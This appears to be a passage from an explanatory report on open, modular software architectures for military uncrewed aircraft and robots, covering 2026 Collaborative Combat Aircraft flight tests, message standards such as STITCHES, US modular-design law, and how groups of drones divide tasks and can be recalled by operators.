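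Air Force Colonel John Dayton told a conference that replacing the interface through which people control the aircraft once took four months and now takes less than five hours (Taylor, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*). This was a laboratory result and covers only the replacement itself. Operators would need more time to learn the new display, and testers would need time to find out whether people misread it under pressure.

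### A British standard and a ground-robot design

PYRAMID, which the UK Ministry of Defence issued as a standard in 2025, divides aircraft software more finely than A-GRA does. It describes a large set of components, each responsible for one subject, such as routes or sensors, and lets each project decide how to arrange them on the aircraft's computers. A-GRA's main boundary lets a buyer replace the whole of mission autonomy, while PYRAMID is meant to let a buyer replace a single part, such as the route planner, and keep most of the mission software.

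The finer division makes it easier to find which component caused a fault, but it also creates more boundaries for engineers to check. Because PYRAMID leaves so much of the arrangement to each project, two components that follow it may still need extra software to translate between them. Each project also largely decides where to draw the line between flight-critical and other software, so a buyer who wants a firm boundary has to ask for one.

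The US Army has tried a similar approach with ground vehicles. *An Open, ROS2, AGVRA-Based Autonomy Software Architecture* (2024) describes SCION, a prototype of a common, government-owned architecture for military ground robots. SCION draws on the Autonomous Ground Vehicle Reference Architecture, which DSIAC's *Applying the Autonomous Ground Vehicle Reference Architecture to MBSE* (2024) describes as a framework and library of standard design models for engineers. SCION is meant to let government and industry reuse each other's code while keeping enough discipline for safety and cyber security.

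SCION uses ROS 2, a free set of robot software used by many universities and companies. Programs in ROS 2 publish messages on named channels, and any program that needs the information subscribes to them. A route planner can therefore publish a speed and heading without specifying which program will carry them out. ROS 2 also lets developers give messages an expiry time, similar to the two-second limit on the mapping drone's request.

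This flexibility suits research, but unless developers turn on access controls, any program on the robot's ROS 2 network can publish to any channel, including one that carries commands to the wheels. An experimental obstacle detector could then drive the robot by mistake. Closed control code on a separate connection, as in the Army board's hybrid design, prevents this error because the detector cannot send commands to the motors.

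### What flew in 2026

The first flights pairing one company's software with another company's aircraft took place in February. The Air Force matched software from RTX Collins with General Atomics' YFQ-42A and software from Shield AI with Anduril's YFQ-44A, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. In the General Atomics flight, a person on the ground sent commands to the Collins software, called Sidekick, and the aircraft carried them out for more than four hours. Open Arsenal's page reports that Sidekick and Shield AI's software, Hivemind, have each flown both General Atomics and Anduril aircraft.

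Anduril's aircraft switched software in flight on 24 February. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reports that the aircraft took off and flew itself to a designated point, where Hivemind took over for a series of planned tests. Anduril's own program, Lattice, then repeated the tests before the aircraft landed. The Air Force was not considering Lattice for the first group of aircraft, so the flight demonstrated the interface more than it compared candidates. Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft made a similar switch, from Hivemind back to Northrop's own Prism software.

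These flights are good evidence that products from different firms can exchange messages through A-GRA and that an aircraft can stay under control while its mission software changes. Repeating the same tests with Lattice was sensible because it kept the aircraft and the tasks constant. But the software change was planned, and an unplanned one, for example after the first program fails mid-turn, would be a harder test.

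Replacing the planning program in flight can also lose instructions the operator gave earlier. Suppose the operator of the mapping drone has instructed the first planner to avoid a field where a rescue helicopter is about to land. If only that planner stored the instruction, its replacement will not have it. The vehicle control software will keep the drone level throughout the change, but the drone may then fly across the helicopter's path. Designers can avoid this by storing such instructions outside both planners and requiring any new planner to read them before it takes over.

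The Air Force's February statement reports which products flew together and concludes that mission software can be separated from the aircraft. It gives no error rate, no count of human interventions, and no account of what happened when a request was late, contradictory or dangerous. The flights tested compatibility, which the Air Force needed to establish first, and a buyer can't use the results to estimate how often either program makes a bad decision.

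The Air Force still moved quickly to production. In June it awarded several contracts for aircraft and software (Singsit, 2026, *US DAF awards contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft and software*). It bought the mission autonomy as "software sold separately" (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). Shield AI won a production contract for Hivemind, which the Air Force wants to use as a common foundation across several aircraft designs (OODA Loop, *US Air Force Deploys Hivemind Software to Enable Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Combat*). A common program is cheaper to maintain than a separate one for each design, but any error in its decisions could appear in every aircraft that uses it.

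The tests became more complicated in the second half of the year. A July exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada took the aircraft out of the usual flight-test setting, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*. Northrop's YFQ-48A, the third prototype, then made its first fully autonomous flight, according to *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026). In October, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reported that the Air Force had directed a YFQ-44A from an F-22 in the air. By 10 November, Hivemind had flown several of the aircraft in formation, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026).

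Formation flight tests the division between mission autonomy and flight autonomy more than solo flight does, because each aircraft's mission autonomy has to choose a path that suits the others, while its flight autonomy has data only on its own aircraft's condition. The next step was Emerald Flag, a large exercise planned for December to test how the drones work with crewed aircraft (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*). Four of the aircraft were taking part in their largest evaluations to date, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*.

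### The crash of April 2026

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The Air Force and the company reviewed the accident together and blamed an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft", according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company corrected the software, and YFQ-42A flights resumed after a pause of about six weeks.

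Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* notes that the autopilot belongs to flight autonomy, which is separate from the mission software that Collins and Shield AI supply. General Atomics' president told Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the company had developed a new, high-performance autopilot for this prototype. The error therefore arose in the part that the architecture treats as the trusted foundation. Separating the mission software can't protect an aircraft from a fault in its own control code, and classifying that code as safety-critical doesn't make it mature.

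The heavier camera mentioned earlier, which shifts a drone's balance without changing any data format, could cause a similar miscalculation. Suppose the drone weighs 10 kilograms, and the new camera is half a kilogram heavier than the old one and sits 40 centimetres ahead of the centre of gravity. The centre of gravity moves forward by 0.5 × 40 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9 centimetres. If nobody updates the figures in the autopilot, it will calculate its corrections using the old weight and balance. The official account of the YFQ-42A crash doesn't mention a change of equipment, but buyers who want freely swappable payloads will have to manage this risk.

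The programme benefited from having two aircraft from different makers. Around the time of the crash, Anduril's YFQ-44A was flying in an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California, with ordinary airmen in charge instead of engineers or test pilots. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's purchases of fighters, said the programme was continuing although flight testing of the YFQ-42A had paused. If both aircraft had used the same new autopilot, the Air Force might have had to ground both.

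### Whether mission software can change without affecting airworthiness

The Air Force claims that both standards allow rapid updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness", which is an aircraft's fitness to fly safely in the conditions authorities have approved it for (Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, July 2026).

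Its own engineers had been more careful six weeks earlier. In their slides, Liu and Noble promise "no airworthiness impacts" from updates under AMS GRA, but only "reduced" impacts under A-GRA. In the 2025 slides, A-GRA likewise only "minimizes" them. The wording probably differs because a program that processes sensor data can be kept well away from the controls, whereas mission autonomy directs where the aircraft flies. The engineers' wording is more believable for A-GRA, and the announcement should have kept it.

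The stronger claim could be true of a particular update if the vehicle control software rejects every request that would take the aircraft outside its safe range of speed, height and manoeuvre. The new program must also leave the control software enough computing time, electrical power and network capacity. In the timing example above, suppose the control loop needs six of its 10 milliseconds on a shared processor. If an updated planner occupies that processor for five milliseconds without a break, the two together need 11 milliseconds and the loop misses its deadline, even though the planner never sends a bad request. A separate processor, or fixed time slots that the planner can't exceed, would prevent this.

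Some of this protection was still under development when the Air Force published the standards. Liu and Noble's high-priority objectives for flight tests include error handling and the management of geozones, which are areas that an aircraft must stay inside or avoid. According to FLYING's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy*, Merlin Labs, a company that automates aircraft, has agreed to help the Air Force work out how aircraft under A-GRA should detect faults and recover from them.

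Even a perfect division between mission decisions and vehicle control would only keep the drone airworthy, because the control software would still accept valid but dangerous requests, like the descent towards an occupied roof described earlier. Suppose a new route planner saves battery by flying in straight lines between survey points, and one of those lines crosses the field where the rescue helicopter is landing. The drone could hit the helicopter even though its control software was working correctly, so tests of that software would not find the problem.

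Defenders of the approach can reply that the Air Force's claim was not about the quality of decisions. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit that tries out the new aircraft, calls mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat". An airliner doesn't need a new airworthiness certificate each time it changes pilots. On this view, the aircraft and whoever directs it are separate safety problems, and dividing the software lets specialists work on each. A faulty planner can be replaced in hours without risking a new error in the controls.

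They can also argue that immature software is safe to try only within firm boundaries. Colonel James Valpiani explains in Airman Magazine's *The AI Test Force* that the Air Force's X-62, a modified fighter, can fly experimental programs that "may perform poorly" because fixed limits and a safety crew protect the aircraft. Helfrich similarly argues that, in the case of the April crash, the Air Force chose to accept more risk in testing to reduce risk in operations, and it found the autopilot's error before the aircraft entered service.

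This is a good argument for dividing the software and testing early with nobody on board. But the comparison with pilots also reveals a gap, because a pilot needs a licence even when the aircraft is airworthy. Examiners test pilots' judgement, and a pilot qualified on one type of aircraft usually needs further training for another. Mission software needs an equivalent check for each kind of task and each aircraft it directs, and again after any update that could change its decisions. If anything, that check is more urgent because A-GRA makes the software easier to install.

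A flaw in mission software can spread across a fleet, whereas a pilot's bad habit affects only the aircraft that pilot flies. Open Arsenal's page advertises the ability to send new behaviours to the entire uncrewed fleet at once. The same channel could deliver a correction just as fast, but only after someone has noticed and understood the error. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* describes a prototype that could help people work out after a flight why a mission with autonomous aircraft unfolded as it did. An operator who has to stop a bad decision during the flight needs that explanation much sooner, or a monitor that can override the mission software without one.

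## Common messages between different makers' machines

A-GRA standardizes the messages between an aircraft and its mission software. Machines from different makers also have to exchange messages with each other, and many use their own formats. Engineers can connect any two machines with a translator, a program that converts one machine's messages into the other's format, but the number of translators needed grows quickly with the number of formats.

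If twelve kinds of machine each use their own message format, connecting every pair takes 12 × 11 = 132 one-way translators. With a common format, each kind needs only two translators, one to it and one from it, for a total of 24. Adding a thirteenth kind then takes two more translators instead of 24.

A common format has less of an advantage in small networks. Three kinds of machine need six translators with or without one. In the landslide search, six translators are also enough if the three machines exchange messages only with the truck, while a common format for all four members would need eight. A common format is worthwhile when many kinds of machine have to work together in unplanned combinations.

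Counting the translators also underestimates the work. *Unified Message Model for Heterogeneous Serial Data Exchange Protocols* (2026) describes how engineers turn each supplier's description into a formal interface document and then into software. They repeat this for backup channels, test rigs and flight-test instruments, and can make a mistake each time.

A common format also has risks. Every message passes through two translators instead of one, and any information the format has no field for is lost. An error in the shared definition can also affect all twelve kinds of machine, whereas an error in a paired translator affects only the two kinds it connects.

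### Standards for land, sea and air

Five standards cover most of this ground for US and NATO forces. All are in use, but they are at different stages of development.

| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| JAUS (Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems) | Messages for driving a robot, reading its position and moving its arm; used mainly on land | Began as a Pentagon project in the 1990s; SAE International, an engineering standards body, now maintains it |
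| The US Army's interoperability profiles | Which JAUS messages a ground robot must support, along with its plugs, mounts and radios | The Army issues them in numbered versions |
| STANAG 4586 | Messages between a control station and a drone | A NATO standard; the fourth edition dates from 2017 |
| UCI (Universal Command and Control Interface) | Tasks and reports exchanged by aircraft, their equipment and command posts | A US Air Force standard, still under revision |
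| UMAA (Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture) | Messages between software modules on uncrewed boats and submarines | The newest of the five; the US Navy is still developing it |

STANAG 4586 allows a drone to keep its own internal message format. The maker can supply a "vehicle-specific module" that translates the control station's standard messages into that format. The standard also defines five levels of access. At the lowest, a station receives the drone's images or data through someone else. Higher levels add direct reception, then control of the camera or other payload, then of the flight, and finally of take-off and landing. If the truck has only the third level of access to the fire brigade's drone, its operators can point the heat camera but can't steer the drone away from a helicopter. A buyer who wants human control therefore has to specify the level of access as well as compliance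 with the standard.

JAUS helps when two people try to command one robot. A controller must request control, and the request includes a number for the controller's level of authority. A controller with a higher number can take over from one with a lower number. This settles whether the truck or the firefighter controls the robot, provided the owners have agreed on how to assign the numbers.

Each standard mostly serves one kind of machine, so a JAUS ground robot and a STANAG 4586 drone still need a translator between them. *Speed Is Life* (2021), from the Mitchell Institute, an American air-power think tank, warns that gateways translating between military data links often delay messages or drop important parts of them. It also argues that a universal standard is unlikely to solve the problem, because older machines would take years to refit and the standard would have to stay fixed for makers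 to design to it, which would keep out newer techniques. The paper's example is the F-22 fighter, whose data link connects it only to other F-22s. The Air Force considered adding the newer F-35's link in 2008 but later dropped it because of cost and changing requirements.

### STITCHES and its graph of conversions

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded an alternative called STITCHES, which generates translators between existing formats and needs no global standard. *STITCHES SoS Technology Integration Tool Chain for Heterogeneous Electronic Systems* (Fortunato, 2016) describes how engineers build a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. Each point is a message, or a field within one, as a particular machine defines it. Each line is a conversion from one definition to another, written by people who understand both.

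To connect two machines, the software searches the graph for a route between their messages. Fortunato gives the example of a sensor, a display and a tracker, which is a program that joins successive detections into a path. The three keep time differently. Engineers have recorded that the tracker's time is the sensor's time minus 17 and the display's time is the sensor's time minus 36. Nobody has written a conversion from the tracker to the display, but the software can go through the sensor by adding 17 and subtracting 36, which gives the tracker's time minus 19. The software then turns the route into one small program and removes unnecessary steps.

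Only 11 such pairings are needed to link twelve kinds of machine, directly or through others. They require 22 one-way conversions, slightly fewer than the 24 for a common format, and a newcomer has to reach agreement with only one existing member. When a maker upgrades a message, it adds a conversion from the new version to the old one, so older machines keep working but don't receive the new information. If an upgraded heat camera began to report the probability that a shape was a person, an older route planner would receive the shape without the probability.

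Fortunato tested the speed of the generated programs on an ordinary workstation. Messages took 0.7 to 1.1 milliseconds to arrive without conversion, and 1.2 to 2 milliseconds with every field converted. The added delay would matter only for a fast control loop. However, the tests involved no network and ran with security and validity checks switched off, so a system in the field would probably be slower.

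Larger trials followed. In 2018 engineers used STITCHES to pass data between a ground station and three aircraft in flight (Iriarte, *Skunk Works, DARPA team demo key capabilities in SoSITE program*, 2018). By April 2019 DARPA had held eight week-long "Gauntlets", in which users, officials and suppliers tried to build a new software architecture (Burkhart, *DCS 2019*, 2019). DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020) reports that STITCHES carried messages between machines in a five-day Air Force demonstration with live aircraft and ships.

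DARPA's Tim Grayson told Breaking Defense that in early trials the software for a new combination of systems was ready in about 45 minutes. Jones (2019), in *Global interoperability without global consensus, a DARPA solution via the STITCHES toolchain*, puts the time at minutes or hours, compared with months or years for conventional work. These figures probably leave out much of the preparation. Fortunato estimates that describing one machine's interface takes days, and engineers must repeat the work for each new version. The published accounts of these trials focus on speed and successful connections, and do not report how often the generated translators passed on a wrong value.

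FedScoop's *DARPA program that could enable JADC2 at risk of slipping through the bureaucratic cracks* reported in early 2021 that DARPA's funding for STITCHES was about to end, that the program fitted no budget category, and that the team behind its database of conversions would disband. The Air Force took over STITCHES that July, according to Defense Daily. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing was the first unit to put it into use, initially with five trained people (AFCEA's *Wing Advances Key Machine-to-Machine Communications Tool*). Work continues on a modest scale under a development agreement from September 2025, which Federal Compass' *FA87502590003* lists as worth up to $17.7 million, with $25,000 committed so far.

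### When a valid message has the wrong meaning

A machine can misinterpret a message that has the right format. Jones describes STITCHES as converting between "semantically equivalent" messages, or messages with the same meaning. But people decide which messages are equivalent when they write the conversions, and the software can't check whether they were right.

The earlier mismatch between two drones that measured height from different starting points was an error of this kind. Clocks can cause a less obvious one. GPS time is 18 seconds ahead of civil time, because timekeepers have added leap seconds to civil time since 1980 but not to GPS time. Suppose the mapping drone stamps its reports with civil time, the heat-camera drone uses GPS time, and both are flying 60 metres above the ground.

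1. At noon civil time the mapping drone passes a survey marker, heading east at eight metres a second. It reports its position, its speed and the time, 12:00:00. The message is valid and every figure in it is correct.
2. The heat-camera drone receives the report almost at once, but its own clock reads 12:00:18. Its planner treats the report as 18 seconds old and assumes that the mapping drone has since flown another 8 × 18 = 144 metres.
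3. The planner wants to cross the mapping drone's path in 20 seconds, at a point 160 metres east of the marker. It calculates that the mapping drone will by then be 144 + 160 = 304 metres east of the marker, so it approves the route.
4. Twenty seconds later the mapping drone is really 160 metres east of the marker, and the two drones collide.

An 18-second delay is believable in a valley with poor radio reception, so the planner has no obvious reason to reject the report. If the map in the truck makes the same correction, the operators will also see a safe gap and won't intervene. If the clocks were the other way round, the reports would appear to come from the future, and a simple check would reject them. A rule rejecting reports that are more than five seconds old or dated in the future would catch the error either way, but it would also discard correct reports that arrived late.

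A conversion can also become wrong after engineers have checked it. Fortunato's slides give no unit for the "minus 17" between sensor and tracker, but GPS time was 17 seconds ahead of civil time when the slides appeared in September 2016. A leap second at the end of that year widened the gap to 18. Any translator that used a fixed 17 seconds to convert between those two clocks would then have been off by one second, which is eight metres for the mapping drone, until someone corrected the conversion and rebuilt the program.

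STITCHES can add monitors that block any message whose values break a stated rule. Such a monitor would stop an impossible latitude but miss an 18-second clock error, because 12:00:00 and 12:00:18 are both valid times. Routes through several machines add another risk, because a conversion written for one purpose may be used for another. For example, an engineer might round positions to the nearest 100 metres for a wall display. If the software later routes positions through that display's format to a collision-avoidance program, each conversion will work as its author intended, but the positions will be too coarse to keep drones apart.

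Even a clear specification can fail to prevent such errors. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after one team's software produced thruster data in pound-force seconds and another team's software read the figures as newton-seconds, the unit specified in the agreed interface. Whether engineers use a shared standard or compare two definitions directly for a STITCHES conversion, they still need to test the final result against the physical world. In the clock example, they could fly one drone past a surveyed point and check where the other drone's planner places the first drone.

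### What US law requires

Congress has made modular design a legal duty in stages. The main provisions are in *Title 10—Armed Forces* of the U.S. Code, which requires programmes to follow MOSA "to the maximum extent practicable".

| Date of the act | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | Applied the requirement to major programmes that passed an early approval stage after 1 January 2019 |
| January 2021 | Extended it to other defence programmes and ordered rules under which contractors deliver descriptions of their interfaces |
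| December 2024 | Gave the Pentagon a year to publish its standards for modular design, with exceptions for particular contracts |
| December 2025 | Tightened the definition to require non-proprietary, machine-readable interfaces, according to War on the Rocks |

The final version of the 2025 act left out a "right to repair" that some members of Congress wanted, according to *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

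The 2021 changes allowed for both standards and translators. An interface could comply with a widely supported standard, or the contractor could deliver a machine-readable description of the interface and how it relates to existing standards. A tool such as STITCHES needs such a description.

Under the second option, the contractor also had to document the "semantic meaning" of the interface, such as the function of each field, but the law required machine-readable form only for the format and the relationship to other standards. Software can check those automatically, while a person may still have to read the documentation to find out what a field means. A contractor could also describe a field as "time of the position report" without stating which clock it uses.

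The 2021 act gave the Pentagon until January 2022 to issue guidance on putting the law into practice, but GAO found that it still hadn't done so in October 2024. Contract regulations required by laws passed in 2011, 2016 and 2021 were still in draft.

### Whether anyone has measured the savings

Fourteen of 20 programmes told GAO they used modular design "to at least some extent", including all six Army programmes. Nine of 11 fast-track programmes said so, compared with five of nine major ones. The programmes reported this themselves, and "some extent" can mean very little. Only four programmes specified a minimum set of replaceable components when they asked companies for proposals, although bidders need that list to know where the boundaries should be.

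None of the 20 programmes had formally compared the costs and benefits. The Pentagon gave GAO two analyses from other sources. One was a consultant's study for Army aviation, which generally supported the claim of savings, but nobody had validated it. The other came from a graduate programme. Officials also pointed to upgrades of the P-8A patrol aircraft and of submarine combat systems as cases where open designs had saved money, but they knew of no widely accepted way to estimate the savings. In a June 2025 report, GAO again found that most programmes reported using modular design, but few planned to combine it with practices such as using a digital twin, a virtual copy of the product that could let engineers test a replacement part before fitting it.

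The financial argument for modular design is plausible because operating and supporting a system accounts for about 70 per cent of its lifetime cost. Suppose a robot programme costs $300 million to buy and $700 million to run over its life. If modular design adds 10 per cent, or $30 million, to the purchase price, it has to cut running costs by only 4.3 per cent to pay for itself. The Pentagon lacks the figures to show whether it does. Programme managers also face the extra $30 million immediately, while any savings may come long after they have left.

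### The case for closed designs

Some programmes had sensible reasons to keep their designs closed. The US Space Force's Weather System Follow-on programme plans only two satellites, and its officials thought upgrades after launch would be too costly, so replaceable parts would bring little benefit. Pentagon engineering officials replied that other satellite programmes could have reused the parts.

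The Air Force planned a modular radar for its B-52 bombers, but leaders told the programme to save money by using an existing radar. Making that radar modular would have cost an estimated $40 million to $60 million and required more testing. Test failures and other problems still delayed the programme by 10 months, but a modular version would have needed further work on top of that.

A closed design can also be safer when it first enters service. One firm can choose a single clock and height reference for the whole machine, avoid the delay of translating messages, and test the exact combination of parts it will deliver. If something goes wrong, the buyer knows which firm has to explain it. With modules from five firms, each may be able to show that its own part met the standard, so the buyer may not know which firm is responsible.

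Much of this advantage depends on the design staying the same, and the buyer still relies on the original firm for every change. Gonzales and Harting's partially open design is one compromise. GAO likewise notes that a system needs open standards only at key interfaces, such as those around parts likely to change or fail.

The argument for closed design is much weaker for connections between machines than within one. The maker of the ground robot can ensure that the robot's camera and wheels use the same clock, but can't choose the clock in the fire brigade's drone.

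## Dividing tasks among many machines

A shared message format lets a drone report that it has searched the eastern slope, but it doesn't determine which machine should search the western one. In the landslide search, the two operators can decide that themselves. With thirty machines, they would spend the whole search assigning tasks, so software has to assign most of them. How that software is organised affects whether a person can foresee what the group will do and whether anyone can call it back.

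### Three ways to coordinate a group

A central planner is a single program that collects every machine's position, battery level and progress, and sends each machine its tasks. In a hierarchy, the operator's program gives larger tasks to team leaders, which divide them among their members. Under distributed agreement, the machines exchange offers and results, and each applies the same rules to work out its own share, with no machine in charge.

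The table compares the three for twelve search drones. In the hierarchy, they form three teams, each with a leader and three members.

| | Central planner | Team leaders | Distributed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What information flows | All twelve drones report to the planner, which sends back tasks | Members report to their leader; leaders send summaries up and tasks down | Each drone sends its offers, position and finished work to the drones within range |
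| If a link fails | The cut-off drone finishes its last task or switches to its fallback | One member loses its leader, or a whole team loses the operator | The separated groups keep working, perhaps on the same zones |
| If the planner or a leader fails | All twelve drones stop receiving tasks | Three drones wait for a new leader | There is no leader to lose, and the others take over a missing drone's work |
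| What a person can see in advance | The whole plan | Each team's task, but not each drone's | The rules and the current claims, which may change |

Ashfaq, Sadik and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Enhanced Holonic Architecture for Self-Adaptive System of Systems*, match these patterns to the types of system of systems. Hierarchies suit directed and acknowledged networks, while distributed control suits collaborative and virtual ones, where nobody has authority to give orders. They consider a single central controller generally unsuitable for a complex system of systems, because everything depends on it and it scales poorly. This objection is weak for the four-member search team, since a second computer in the truck could hold a copy of the plan, but it becomes serious when there are many machines or when they often lose contact with the truck.

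Replacing a lost leader is difficult because the other members can't tell whether a silent leader has crashed or is only behind a ridge. If they choose a new leader while the old one is still working, the team has two leaders. A common remedy is to let a group choose a leader only if it contains more than half of the team. In a team of four drones, three that lose contact with their leader are a majority, so they can replace it, and the old leader has to give up its role. If the team splits two and two, neither pair can have a leader and all four drones wait, which is safe but stops the search.

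Distributed agreement avoids this problem, but the drones need time to agree. Suppose the twelve drones are strung out along a valley and each can reach only its neighbours. An update from one end must pass through eleven links to reach the other, which takes 5.5 seconds at half a second per link. A drone flying at eight metres a second covers 44 metres in that time. Until the update arrives, the drones at the two ends are following different versions of the plan.

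### An auction with two drones and two zones

Machines often share out tasks by auction. Each machine bids its estimated cost for a task, and the lowest bid wins. Suppose two drones have to search two zones, one each, and the cost is flying time in minutes:

| | Zone 1 | Zone 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 | 6 |
| Drone B | 5 | 12 |

The simplest auction takes the cheapest bid first:

1. Both drones bid on both zones.
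2. The lowest of the four bids is A's 4 for zone 1, so A gets zone 1.
3. Only drone B and zone 2 remain, so B gets zone 2 at a cost of 12.
4. The total is 4 + 12 = 16 minutes.

The other possible assignment sends A to zone 2 and B to zone 1, for a total of 6 + 5 = 11 minutes. Because the drones fly at the same time, the search would also finish after six minutes instead of twelve. The simple auction does not find this assignment because it does not account for how the first award affects the other drone. Giving zone 1 to A takes two minutes off A's time but adds seven to B's.

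A central planner with all four figures can compare the two totals and choose the lower one, 11. The drones can reach the same result by themselves if the auction adds a penalty to any zone they both want. With a penalty of 3 on zone 1, A compares 4 + 3 = 7 with 6 and switches to zone 2. B compares 5 + 3 = 8 with 12 and stays with zone 1. But the penalty has to rise in steps, and each step needs another exchange of messages, any of which may be late.

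The effect of a late bid depends on which bid it is:

- **B's bid of 5 for zone 1 is late.** The simple auction still costs 16, because that bid would not have won anything. The central planner does worse than before. Without a figure for B in zone 1 it can't consider the better assignment, so its total rises from 11 to 16.
- **A's bid of 4 for zone 1 is late.** The lowest bid on hand is now B's 5, so the simple auction sends B to zone 1 and A to zone 2. The total falls to 11. Here the missing information has improved the result.

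In the second case, both drones go to different zones than before, although neither has a fault and nothing on the ground has changed. An operator who has watched the same search work one way in training may see it work the other way during a real mission.

If there is no auctioneer, the drones can also disagree about who won. Suppose A has received all four bids, but A's bids take 20 seconds to reach B. A calculates that it has won zone 1 with a bid of 4. B has only its own bids, so it calculates that it has won zone 1 with a bid of 5. Both fly there. When A's bids arrive, B recalculates and turns towards zone 2, after flying up to 160 metres in the wrong direction. The operator sees B reverse course on the map for no visible reason. The designers could make each drone wait for confirmation before it sets off, but then a broken link would leave both drones waiting.

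The values used in bidding are also hard to set. *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (Sriganesh, Maier and colleagues, 2024) reviews the 2021 Subterranean Challenge, a DARPA contest in which one person directed a team of different robots through unknown underground spaces. One team, from the Australian research agency CSIRO, assigned tasks through a market of this kind. It had trouble tuning the rewards and had to adjust them for different environments. It also had to add manual tasks so that the market could take account of the operator's guidance. Rewards that work well in a mine may therefore send robots to poor locations in a cave, even if every bid arrives on time.

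### Calling the machines back

A central planner lets operators look for errors and stop the group in one place. Halting the planner prevents machines from receiving new tasks, but those already under way also need to stop, so tasks should expire unless the planner renews them. Centralization also makes an error in the planner more serious. If the planner's map still shows a bridge that a landslide has carried away, the planner may send every ground robot there.

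Recalling a distributed group is harder because its main strength, covering for a missing member, can counteract the recall. Suppose the operator recalls drone A from zone 1 because the rescue helicopter is about to land there. Working as designed, the other drones' programs detect that no drone is searching zone 1, hold a new auction and send drone B, which is then in the helicopter's way.

The operator therefore has to withdraw the task as well as the machine, and the withdrawal has to reach every drone that might bid for the task. A drone that was out of contact behind a ridge may still list zone 1 as unsearched and offer it again when it rejoins the others. Designers can reduce this risk by having drones record withdrawn tasks and by giving every task an expiry time. But nobody can shorten the time remaining while the link is down, so with a five-minute expiry, a drone out of contact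 may keep searching for up to five minutes after the recall.

Even with a single robot, rules about who may command it can make it harder to stop. In the design that Sriganesh and colleagues built after the contest, a control station can "lock" a robot, which then discards commands from every other station until the first one releases the lock. This keeps the robot from acting on contradictory orders from two operators. But if the truck holds the lock and its radio fails, the firefighter beside the robot can't take over. A safer version would accept a stop command from any authorised station and let the lock expire after a period of silence from the station holding it.

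Some designs combine the patterns. Ashfaq and colleagues describe earlier work in which the software switches between control patterns as conditions change. The search team could use a central plan when the radio is good and distributed agreement when it is not. The operators would need to know which pattern was in use, because recalling one drone has different consequences under each.

### Group control in Ukraine, the United States and China

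The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software for distributed groups of drones. Its chief executive, Alex Fink, described the software's three layers in Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Autonomy Stack*. The bottom layer handles software updates, video and encrypted radio messages between drones. The middle layer lets each drone make its own decisions from the information it has, with no swarm leader. The top layer divides the mission among the drones. Fink said that people still choose and prioritize the targets, while the software flies the drones.

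Swarmer can use drones from several manufacturers in one mission, which matters in a country with more than 500 drone manufacturers. This account comes from the seller and does not include how often drones have conflicting task assignments or how long a recall takes to reach all of them. Fink also described a mode, not yet in use, in which people would approve a type of target and an area some minutes in advance instead of approving each target. Human control in that mode would depend heavily on people being able to withdraw approval in time.

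Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) reports that Ukrainian units still normally operate drones one at a time rather than as a group. The AI functions already routine in Ukraine are narrower, such as help with navigation, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

On 8 January 2026, a Pentagon experiment called Swarm Forge used a hierarchy of one leader drone and three followers. The official video's narrator said the leader would identify what to strike. Auterion, which supplied the software, said a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). Both accounts may describe the same process, with the leader locating what the person had chosen, but they give different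 impressions of who made the decision. A hierarchy makes such confusion easy because the leader passes on orders that may have come from a person or from its own software.

Much less is reliably known about Chinese group-control software. Public displays show that Chinese organisations can fly many drones together, but they reveal little about how the drones divide tasks or what they do when a link fails. The number of drones in the air is poor evidence of how well they coordinate, because a formation can follow paths that engineers worked out beforehand. The US Navy's earlier LOCUST trials also used choreographed manoeuvres, and its SWARM trials put about a dozen boats through very simple ones, as Defense One notes.

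### The Pentagon's orchestrator

An orchestrator is software that turns one operator's instruction into tasks for many machines. CSIS places it in a layer above the machines, where it builds a shared picture of events, assigns tasks, keeps aircraft apart and tracks each drone's owner and location. To the operator, it looks like a central planner, but the machines may still divide the details among themselves.

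On 13 January 2026, the Pentagon opened a $100 million prize challenge for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), this software should turn a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for machines of any make. The unit, which buys technology from commercial firms, ran the challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the successor to an earlier programme for buying thousands of cheap drones. Companies had until 25 January to apply and would then go through a series of "sprints". Any company that failed a sprint would be eliminated.

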